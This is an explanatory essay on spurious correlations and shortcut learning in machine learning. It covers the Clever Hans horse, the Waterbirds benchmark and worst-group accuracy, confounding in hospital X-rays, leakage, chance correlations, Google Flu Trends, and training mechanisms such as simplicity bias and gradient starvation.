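# Spurious patterns learned from data: finding them before deployment and preventing them with theory-grounded models

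## What a spurious pattern is

A spurious pattern is an association that helps predict the right answer within one set of data but stops helping, or misleads, on other data. In machine learning, developers fit a rule to examples instead of writing the rule themselves. The fitted rule can rely on a spurious pattern and still do well in the usual tests, so people often discover the fault only after they have begun to depend on the results.

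Most work on spurious patterns concerns supervised models. A supervised model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an answer, such as the kind of animal in it. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. Developers collect examples with known answers, called training data, and an algorithm changes the parameters step by step to reduce the average error on those examples.

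A low error on the training data proves little, since a function with enough parameters can memorise the examples. Developers therefore keep some examples back from training and measure the model's accuracy on those. This held-out test set exposes memorisation, but it usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it does not expose an association that runs through the whole collection. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test examples often contain the same spurious correlations as the training examples, and accuracy then overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. The trouble starts with a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A new camera or a change of season can cause one.

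### Clever Hans

Researchers call this kind of undeserved success the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans seemed able to calculate, read and keep track of the calendar, and he answered by tapping a hoof. He answered strangers as well as his master, and a commission of thirteen men found no trickery. That autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see.

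Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), translated from a German book of 1907, reports the results. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. In the trials with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could still see the questioner and 6% of the time when he certainly could not. Questioners bent forward a little after asking the question and, without noticing, jerked their heads up slightly at the right tap, which was Hans's cue to stop.

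Visitors who brought Hans, the horse, new sums and new questioners were in effect running a held-out test. He kept passing because the questioners generally knew the answer and so gave him the cue. Only trials that separated the cue from the answer could show what he was using.

### Core and spurious features

A feature is any property of an input that a model can use. A core feature is one whose link to the right answer holds wherever the model will be used. A spurious feature helps to predict the answer in the training data, but after deployment it does not help, or does not help in the same way. For Hans, the number on the card was the core feature and the questioner's head was the spurious one. A spurious pattern is the association in the data between a spurious feature and the answer. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on. A model can be trained on data that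 contain a spurious pattern without learning the shortcut.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) found separate groups of researchers working on the same problem under the names "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounder", often without defining any of them precisely. "Confounder" also has a narrower sense worth keeping, which is a variable that influences both the inputs and the answer and so creates an association between them.

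### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard example is a dataset of bird pictures that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers took photographs from an existing collection that records each bird's species and exact outline. They counted seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

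The result is four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The test set has the same four groups in very different proportions, because half the images in each class have a land background and half have a water background.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Answer of a classifier that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
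| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95%) and misclassify all 240 in the two small groups. It would score about the same on a held-out set with the same proportions, but its accuracy would drop to 50% on the evenly split test set.

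Average accuracy hides this because small groups count for so little in it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still average 98.8% on data with the same mix. Sagawa and later researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any single group.

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups of (right answers in the group ÷ examples in the group)

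The classifier that uses only the background is 95% accurate on average but 0% accurate on its worst group. Tossing a coin would do better on that group, since it is about 50% accurate on every group.

Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, an image-recognition network, in the ordinary way, and it fitted every training image perfectly. On the test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training data, and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the images, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to that of a model that uses only the background.

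Such figures make a shortcut likely but do not prove it, since a network may also do badly on a small group because it saw few examples. A more direct check is to remove the background. *ExMap* (2024) reports that doing so on Waterbirds images lowered a conventionally trained network's test accuracy from 98.1% to 44.2%. Part of that drop may occur because the training images did not include birds on empty backgrounds. But a method designed to reduce reliance on the background lost only 17.5 points on the same images, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

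Waterbirds is artificial, and its designers chose the 95%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also appears in data that wasn't made by pasting images together. In a collection of celebrity portraits used to train models to tell blond hair from dark, only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average there and 41.1% on the worst group. In another task, a model must decide, among other things, whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" accompany contradictions unusually often in that data, and accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. Waterbirds has a pattern whose exact strength is known, which is an advantage, and researchers still use it, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

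Worst-group accuracy can only detect reliance on a spurious feature that someone already suspects, because that feature is used to define the groups. To test for reliance on the background, for example, someone must first mark each picture with a group label that records its background.

### The formal definition

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact formal version. Their own subject is the choice of optimisation algorithms, but the definition carries over to any supervised model. Split the input into two parts, c and s, and write y for the right answer. Then c is the core feature and s the spurious feature if both of these hold:

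- in the training data, P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c)
- in use, P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

P(y | c) is the probability of an answer y given the core feature c, and P(y | c, s) is its probability given both c and the spurious feature s. The two probabilities differ during training because s adds information about y beyond what c gives, but they are equal when the model is in use.

In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them, but only 5% of landbirds do. Suppose a bird is so small and blurred that its shape alone leaves even odds between waterbird and landbird. If the blur is unrelated to the background, a water background multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 19 (95 divided by 5), raising the probability from 50% to 95%. In the test set, half of each class has water behind it, so the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. A model that applies the training factor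 of 19 to the test set will be confident about such pictures but wrong on half of them.

The blur in this example matters because a bird's species determines whether it counts as a waterbird. When the species can be identified with certainty, the background adds no information, even in the training data. So if c is the species, the background is not spurious under the formal definition. The definition fits only if c is the information about the bird that a model can extract from the image. It has a similar problem when a spurious feature always accompanies the answer. If every waterbird in the training data had water behind it, and the bird's shape also gave the answer away, neither feature would add anything to the other, yet a model could still rely on the background and fail later. The condition on use is also strict, because real waterbirds do spend more time near water, so in most places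 the association would weaken without vanishing. The looser wording, "does not help, or does not help in the same way", covers all of these cases and is safer to use. The formal version is most useful for explaining why the spurious feature helps a model during training.

### Spurious relative to what

Both versions mention the place of use, so no feature is spurious in itself. If a bird classifier were used only on pictures with the training proportions, the background would stay informative, and a model that ignored it would make more mistakes. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a version of this trade-off for a family of linear models, where some reliance on the spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the same source. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, likewise call these correlations spurious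 because they tend to change when real-world data shift.

A rival view is that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts a correlation as spurious if it involves a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way, however strong or stable the correlation is. If the developers wanted to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. Bell and Wang (2024) go further in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. They studied how researchers use the word "spurious" and concluded that no fixed statistical property determines whether a correlation is acceptable, and that this is a judgement that depends on the situation, including ethical considerations.

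The two views differ on features that predict well everywhere the model will be used, but for reasons its users would reject. Statistics will not resolve this disagreement. For judging whether a model will fail after deployment, the better criterion is whether a feature predicts well where the model will be used, since anyone with data from there can check it. Under this criterion, developers need to know where their model will be used before they can say which of its features are spurious.

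### Data-only, process and theory-guided models

Everything so far concerns data-only models, which learn the relation between inputs and answers from examples, with no theory of the subject built in. A spam filter trained on messages that people have marked as junk is one example. A process model consists of equations or simulations taken from established theory, with at most a few fitted parameters. Astronomers use such a model to compute sunrise times from the Earth's rotation and orbit, without needing to learn from a long record of past sunrises. A theory-guided model also learns from examples, but its training objective or structure encodes domain theory. For instance, a home thermostat could learn from past readings how quickly a house warms up, with a penalty during training for any forecast in which an empty, unheated house grows warmer through a freezing night. Process models and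 theory-guided models are both theory-grounded models, which their advocates recommend as a guard against spurious patterns.

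## How spurious patterns get into data

A spurious feature can become associated with the right answer in four main ways. A third variable may influence both (confounding), the rule for including cases may create a correlation between them (selection), the answer may itself produce the feature (leakage), or the two may be correlated by chance. The difference matters because a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

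### Confounding

The place where data come from is a common confounder. Each hospital has its own X-ray machines and its own way of marking images, and it also has its own mix of patients. Traces of the hospital in the image therefore help to predict the disease, although neither causes the other:

traces in the image ← hospital → pneumonia

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained the same kind of image-recognition network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They held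 out a fifth of the patients at those two hospitals for testing and used the Indiana images only as an external test.

They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Held-out images, same source | Other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
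| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, about the same as the networks trained on a single hospital. Its large advantage on the pooled test set came from comparing images across hospitals. Most pooled images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank most pairs correctly. A rule that ignored the images and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

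Zech and colleagues trained a network solely to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cameras and clinics can leave comparable traces in photographs of skin.

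None of this proves that the pneumonia networks relied on which hospital an image came from, so the researchers ran an experiment. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When 5% of patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When hospital and disease were strongly linked, with pneumonia in 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the held-out images but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

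The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. In the comparison with natural pneumonia rates, the network trained on both hospitals scored highest of the three at Indiana, so pooling the data did not visibly make it worse. The clearest harm in that comparison was that its developers would have expected a score of 0.931 but got 0.815.

Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department had portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The software that labelled cases from Mount Sinai's reports also counted a case as pneumonia more readily than the labelling at the other sites did, so recorded pneumonia rates can differ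 between hospitals because of labelling as well as how common the disease is.

### Selection

Selection creates an association at the point where cases enter the dataset. It happens when both the feature and the answer affect whether a case gets in:

feature → inclusion in the dataset ← answer

Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have a broken arm and 100 have pneumonia. The two are unrelated, so 10 people have both. A clinic sees everyone with either condition and nobody else, so it has 190 patients. All 90 patients without a broken arm have pneumonia, but only 10 of the 100 with a broken arm do. A model that diagnosed pneumonia whenever the arm was intact would correctly classify 180 of the clinic's 190 patients, but only 180 of the town's 1,000 people.

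Choosing which cases to record can have a similar effect in research data. In *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology*, Eid, Elmarakeby and colleagues (2021) examined seven models that use amino-acid sequences to predict whether two proteins interact. The training data consist of pairs known to interact and pairs that probably do not. Some proteins appear much more often among the interacting pairs than among the others. Some proteins do have many partners, but the imbalance also depends on which experiments biologists ran and which pairs the compilers included.

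The best AUCs for predicting whether two proteins interact were 0.83, 0.99 and 0.92 on three collections of human proteins. Eid and colleagues then replaced the protein sequences with random ones, which removed all the biology the models were supposed to learn. The AUCs changed by an average of 0.01 or less. A random sequence presumably still identified its protein, so a model could learn which proteins usually appeared in interacting pairs. To check this, they described each protein only by how often it appeared in the interacting and non-interacting training pairs, and came within 0.05 of the best AUCs. When they hid the sequences and made each protein appear equally often in both kinds of pair, the predictions became close to random.

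The models also did worse on independent data. When tested on the third collection, those trained on the first lost an average of 0.14 in AUC and those trained on the second lost 0.33, even though every protein in the test had appeared in training. Real differences between the collections could explain some of that loss, but not why the models did just as well with random sequences.

Models built to detect COVID-19 from recorded coughs raise similar doubts. If most of the infected volunteers sought a test because they felt ill, while the uninfected ones come from the general public, symptoms will correlate more strongly with infection in the recordings than in the population. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* cites findings that models score lower when researchers control for sources of bias, and much lower when tested on another dataset. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022),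 in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found no sign that such models do better than a simple checklist of symptoms.

### Leakage

Leakage means that a model learns from information that will not exist when it has to make a prediction. Often the feature is a consequence of the answer:

answer → feature

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Doctors prescribe those drugs after the diagnosis, so the prescription reveals the diagnosis in old records. But a new patient who has not yet been diagnosed has no prescription.

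Spurious patterns can also get into image data when the images show signs of treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues point out that these tubes appear in many of the NIH X-rays labeled with that condition. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testing the network on another hospital's archive might not reveal the fault, because doctors there also use chest tubes and the same association would appear in their X-rays.

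Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of errors in research that uses machine learning. Across the 17 fields covered, leakage affected 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. These totals depend on which fields someone has reviewed, so they are not an error rate. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 papers.

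Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly. They include studies with no separate test set, studies with the same examples in both training and test data, and studies whose test set comes from the wrong population, such as the pneumonia study. Only seven of the 41 reviews on the list mention features the model should not have had. The totals are therefore stronger evidence that published accuracy is often too high than that models often train on consequences of the answer.

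The effect on a field can still be large. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars whose authors had shared all their code and data. Four contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. The other three mishandled missing values, for example by filling gaps in the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared or nearly did, shrinking in one paper from 0.14 of AUC to 0.01.

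### Chance

An association can also appear with no cause behind it. If someone compares enough variables with the answer, a few will match it well by luck. For p variables that are unrelated to the answer and to each other, and n independent observations, the largest correlation with the answer, ignoring its sign, is roughly

√(2 ln p / n)

as long as this value is well below 1. Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from a more general result that Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) proved in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*

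In a sample of n observations, the correlation between two unrelated variables typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 observations. The largest of p such correlations is about √(2 ln p) times the typical one, or 4.3 times for 10,000 variables. So with n = 100 and p = 10,000, the largest correlation among the unrelated variables should be about 0.43. (A more exact calculation gives just under 0.4.) If a researcher had picked one variable in advance, the chance of finding a correlation that large by luck would be about 1 in 100,000, but the largest among 10,000 candidates should come close to it.

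Combining variables makes chance fits even closer. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a standard method chose 25 of 47,292 measurements of gene activity to reproduce another gene's activity in 90 people, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured ones. They argue that this correlation should be compared with the best that 25 variables could reach if none of the candidates were related to that gene's activity.

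A held-out test usually exposes chance patterns, because luck in one sample does not carry over to another. The test fails if researchers used the test examples when choosing the variables. It can also fail if the test examples are not independent of the training examples, a particular danger with records made over time.

The n in the formula counts independent observations. This week's temperature is close to last week's, so 100 weekly readings contain less information than 100 unrelated ones. Suppose that two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.5 between one week's value and the next, and that this correlation halves with each additional week. For judging the correlation between the two series, 100 weeks are then equivalent to about 60 independent observations, and the formula gives 0.55 instead of 0.43. Slower changes reduce the number of independent observations further. Two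 series that each rise and fall once a year will agree for months at a time if their peaks happen to coincide, but those months are closer to a single coincidence than to a separate one each week.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's estimates took about a day.

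Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They started with the 50 million most common search queries and made no attempt to remove those unrelated to flu. For each query they fitted this equation in each of nine regions:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, Q is the query's share of all searches, and ε is the error. The logit of a proportion x is ln(x / (1 − x)), and the two β values are fitted parameters. The data covered 128 weeks in each region, spread over four flu seasons. The researchers fitted each equation on 96 of the weeks and tested it on the other 32, and did this four times so that each week was used for testing once. This required fitting 450 million models.

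The researchers ranked the search queries by how well each matched the CDC's flu figures on average, then combined progressively more of the top queries. The top 45 gave the best fit. All 45 were related to flu or associated illnesses, but 19 of the next 55 were not, including "high school basketball". The final model used the 45 queries' combined share of searches and was fitted to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions). On 42 later weeks not used in the selection, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

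The system then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season, and Google's engineers revised it that year. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. It overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that it was predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. Its average error was 56% larger than that of a simple forecast from the CDC's own older figures and the time of year. But adding Google's estimates to that forecast improved it, so the searches did contain real information about flu.

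The reason Google Flu Trends failed is still in dispute. Lazer and colleagues blame the first version's miss on how the developers selected search queries. They argue that with 50 million candidates and 1,152 data points, some queries were very likely to match past flu levels without being related to flu, and they call the result "part flu detector, part winter detector". They also say the developers weeded out terms such as those about high school basketball, whereas Ginsberg and colleagues report that those terms simply ranked below the cut-off.

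The formula for chance correlations supports only part of this argument. With 1,152 independent points and 50 million candidates, the largest correlation expected by luck is about 0.18, far below what the model achieved. But the points were far from independent, since neighbouring weeks resemble each other and the nine regions have similar winters, so luck could have produced correlations much higher than 0.18. Luck is still unlikely to have been the main factor, because an automatic search with no built-in knowledge of flu would be very unlikely to select 45 flu-related queries by chance.

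Seasonality better explains the 2009 failure. Basketball and flu are both seasonal, so the time of year is a confounder, and queries about colds may be partly seasonal too. Testing on the 42 held-out weeks could not reveal this because they covered another ordinary winter.

The overestimates after 2011 need another explanation, since they came from the revised version. A common explanation is that alarming news reports led healthy people to search for flu, a risk that Ginsberg and colleagues had mentioned in 2009. Lazer and colleagues reply that a scare in one season cannot explain two years of overestimates, and that the system had handled earlier scares. They suspect changes to the search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever.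 Either change could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Consistent with this explanation, searches for flu treatments rose and fell with the system's errors. The evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the 45 queries, so outsiders could not test them directly.

### What more data would cure

More data of the same kind reduces chance patterns. Quadrupling the number of independent observations halves the largest chance correlation, and with 10,000 candidate variables, about 1,840 observations bring it down to 0.1. Measuring more variables on the same cases raises it, but only slowly, because it depends on the number of variables, p, only through the logarithm of p.

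More data from the same source does not remove the associations created by confounding, selection and leakage, because they are real features of that source. Another million X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai would not change the difference in pneumonia rates, and would give a network more examples to learn it from. More records from the clinic in the invented town would still leave out people who had neither complaint, and more old medical records would still show prescriptions that came after the diagnosis. These problems call for different data, such as images from other hospitals, cases that the original rule excluded, or records cut off when the model would have to predict. For Google Flu Trends, data from more ordinary winters would have removed queries that matched by luck, but not those that followed the calendar. Past searches could not have shown how people would search after Google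 changed its site.

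## Why training favours spurious features

A spurious feature can help during training when the core feature is unclear, as with the blurred bird. But models also rely on spurious features when the core feature alone would be enough to get every answer right. Many parameter settings can fit the same examples, so the explanation lies in how training arrives at one of them.

### A worked example

Suppose the right answer y is either +1 or −1, and a model receives two features. The core feature always equals y. The spurious feature equals 4y in 95% of cases and −4y in the other 5%, the exceptions. The model is a linear classifier, which computes

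score = core weight × core feature + spurious weight × spurious feature

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0 it would be right every time, in training and anywhere else.

Logistic regression finds the weights by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the average penalty fastest. Write m for y × score, which is positive when the classifier is right. The penalty on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the example pushes each weight by

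y × feature ÷ (1 + e^m)

Both weights start at zero, so m is 0 and the divisor is 2 for every example. The average push is 1/2 on the core weight and (0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 4) ÷ 2 = 1.8 on the spurious weight. The spurious feature is less reliable, but it is four times as large, so its weight grows 3.6 times as fast. After the first step, the classifier gets all the exceptions wrong.

### When the training data contain no exceptions

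A small or one-sided collection may include no exceptions at all. The two features then agree in every training example, and infinitely many pairs of weights classify all of them correctly, a situation known as underspecification. Three of these pairs are:

| Core weight | Spurious weight | Sum of squared weights | m when the features agree | m when the spurious feature reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
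| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1 | −1 |
| 1/17 | 4/17 | 1/17 | 1 | −15/17 |

The pair of weights in the last row is the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all pairs that give every training example an m of at least 1. It puts the boundary between the two answers as far as possible from the nearest training examples. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic penalty keeps increasing the weights, but their ratio settles at the maximum-margin ratio, here 1 to 4. The resulting model classifies every training example correctly but is wrong whenever the spurious feature reverses.

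A spurious feature with large values can produce a given score with a small weight, so the solution with the smallest weights relies heavily on it, even though the training procedure is not designed to select spurious features.

### When the training data contain exceptions

With exceptions in the data, the weights must satisfy two conditions:

- core weight + 4 × spurious weight ≥ 1
- core weight − 4 × spurious weight ≥ 1

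Adding them shows that the core weight must be at least 1, so the maximum-margin solution has a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0. Gradient descent eventually makes the spurious feature's contribution to the score negligible relative to the core feature's, but this can take a very long time. With a step size of 0.1, the classifier misclassifies the exceptions for about the first 240 steps. The spurious feature's contribution is still a fifth of the core feature's after about 37,000 steps, and a tenth after about 57 million. Progress slows because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as m grows.

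After those first 240 steps, the classifier also gets the exceptions right, so the remaining spurious weight causes no errors on cases like those in training. It can cause errors if the spurious feature is stronger in deployment. Even after 37,000 steps, a reversed spurious feature larger than 20 would flip the classifier's answer.

### Geometric and statistical skews

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied a general form of this example. They chose easy tasks, where the core feature always gives the right answer and a linear classifier can use it. They found two ways training still goes wrong.

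They call the slow approach to weights of 1 and 0 a statistical skew. It arises only because examples in which the features agree outnumber the exceptions. They proved that the spurious feature's share of the score, relative to the core feature's, shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Their upper limit on that share also contains the factor ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of examples in which the features agree. This factor is 0 when p is 50% and about 2.9 when p is 95%, so a stronger pattern keeps its influence for longer.

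Researchers tested whether neural networks rely more on a spurious mark when it agrees with the answer in most of the training images. They made two copies of a set of images and added a mark that agreed with the answer in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large. Duplicating images does not move the maximum-margin boundary, so any added reliance on the mark must come from the imbalance in numbers. Networks trained on the unbalanced set lost more accuracy when the mark changed, both on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs.

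Training data without exceptions is the extreme form of a geometric skew. A milder form occurs when there are a few exceptions, since a small group is likely to contain fewer difficult examples. Suppose the core feature now varies in size between 0.2 and 1, still with the right sign, and all the exceptions in the training data have a core feature of size 1. A classifier that used only the core feature would need a weight of 5 to give the hardest examples an m of 1. The maximum-margin solution instead has a core weight of 5/3 and a spurious weight of 1/6. It classifies every training example correctly, including the exceptions. But when the spurious feature reverses, this classifier is wrong whenever the core feature is smaller than 0.4.

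Nagarajan and colleagues found that the smallest weights that fit a set of real images grow as the set grows, and they suspect that larger sets contain harder examples. When the weights grow this way, using the core feature to fit only the few images that the spurious feature would misclassify takes much smaller weights than using it to fit the whole set. The maximum-margin solution therefore uses the spurious feature for the rest.

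They also proved that when neither skew is present, linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature in the easy tasks they studied. The proof does not extend to deep networks or harder tasks, and they stress that no single mechanism explains every failure.

### Simplicity bias

In the worked example, both features are equally easy to turn into an answer and differ only in size and reliability. Real features also differ in complexity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works for everything except polar bears, while shape works almost always but requires a more complicated rule. Training tends to find models that use the simpler rule, which is called simplicity bias.

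Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four. The researchers built datasets in which several features of different complexity each predicted the class perfectly, and trained networks on them. Then they shuffled one feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the class, and checked whether performance fell.

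Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple one.

In a more realistic version, each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph of a vehicle below it. Images in one class always paired a zero with a car, and images in the other always paired a one with a truck. Four standard image-recognition networks relied entirely on the digit. Swapping cars for trucks, or trucks for cars, had no effect on their answers, although one of the networks could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue.

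In these datasets the simple feature was always right in training, so ignoring the others did not lower training accuracy. Shah and colleagues therefore also tested a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy, alongside complex features that were each 100% reliable. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out data. A search over step sizes and other training settings did not change this. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even without a distribution shift.

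Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, which is a layer of calculations between input and output. It is still a hypothesis that spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones. A background of water is plausibly simpler than the shape of a duck, but nobody can count the straight pieces that either requires. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier experiments used partly artificial images because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They offer a rigorous treatment for networks with one hidden layer.

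### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for why a network stops learning other features once it relies on the one favoured by simplicity bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

In the worked example, the strength of each training example's effect on the weights is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at the start but only 0.05 once m reaches 3. Once the spurious feature gives most examples a high m, those examples have almost no effect on the core weight either. With the exceptions included, the core weight grows at a rate of 0.5 at first. Within a few dozen steps the rate falls to about 0.09, and half of that comes from the 5% of examples that are exceptions.

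One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap across the training examples. The proof covers very wide networks trained with logistic loss to distinguish two classes.

Their remedy adds a second penalty on the size of the network's outputs. This stops the network from becoming extremely confident on the basis of one feature, so it keeps learning the others from the training examples. On the celebrity portraits, where blond men are rare, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. That result supports the mechanism, although this version of the penalty had four settings to tune.

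In a second test, on images of coloured digits, colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and the penalty gave 68.4%. This result is weaker evidence for starvation because the researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so digit shape could predict at most 75% of them and colour was the more reliable feature in training. They also used the test data to choose the settings.

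Despite starvation, networks often learn core features alongside spurious ones but give the core features too little weight. Some repairs use the core features the network has already learned.

### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that these accounts tend to mix. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right answer in training, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the worked example, the core feature is more predictive (100% against 95%), but the spurious feature is more available because it is larger.

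The researchers generated data with one core and one spurious feature and varied predictivity and availability separately. Some use of a spurious feature can be optimal, so they compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data and called any excess reliance on the spurious feature shortcut bias. When the spurious feature was available enough, networks relied on it more than on a more predictive core feature. In one set of experiments, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the spurious one 85%, but the spurious one was 64 times as large. Adding layers to the network increased the bias.

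They found the same effect in images. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the answer. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even when that colour was the less reliable clue. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

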